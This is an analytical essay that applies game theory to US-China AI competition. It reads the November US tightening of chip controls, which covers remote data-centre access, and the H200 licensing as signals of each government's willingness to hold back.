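On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced that it was tightening China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The change was the American government's clearest act of competition that month, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed".

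Chip controls slow the rival without slowing the country that imposes them, so they are an obvious move in a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, but a state in an assurance game might also impose them as insurance. They could make it easier for America to hold back and harder for China. With the profitable technology at a danger of 7, each side needs to be 78 per cent confident that the other will hold back before holding back itself. If controls reduced America's loss from being left behind (v) from 4 to 2, it would need only 71 per cent. If they raised China's loss from 4 to 6, because a country short of chips would find it harder to catch up, China would need 82 per cent.

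How the United States uses the extra time is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the rule itself. A government that wanted mutual restraint could use a safer lead to slow its own companies, or offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. The Trump administration has announced no such plan, and Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead suggest that it wants to use the time to stay ahead.

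AsiaOne reports, however, that China can still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. This makes sense if Washington is weighing income against security, but would be unexpected if it cared only about winning. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own supply. If so, China may be willing to accept slower progress now so that the United States can't cut it off later, which fits a government that expects the rivalry to last.

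Beijing can probably learn more from the rule than from the talks, because Washington gave up sales to impose the rule, whereas the dialogue required no sacrifice. A Chinese official who was unsure whether the United States would ever reciprocate restraint would have reason to be less confident after 19 November, even if American officials meant the rule as insurance. China has made no comparable sacrifice that American officials could point to as evidence of good faith. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If either government offered to open its largest data centres to inspection, provided the other did the same, the offer would reveal more about its payoffs than anything the two have agreed so far.
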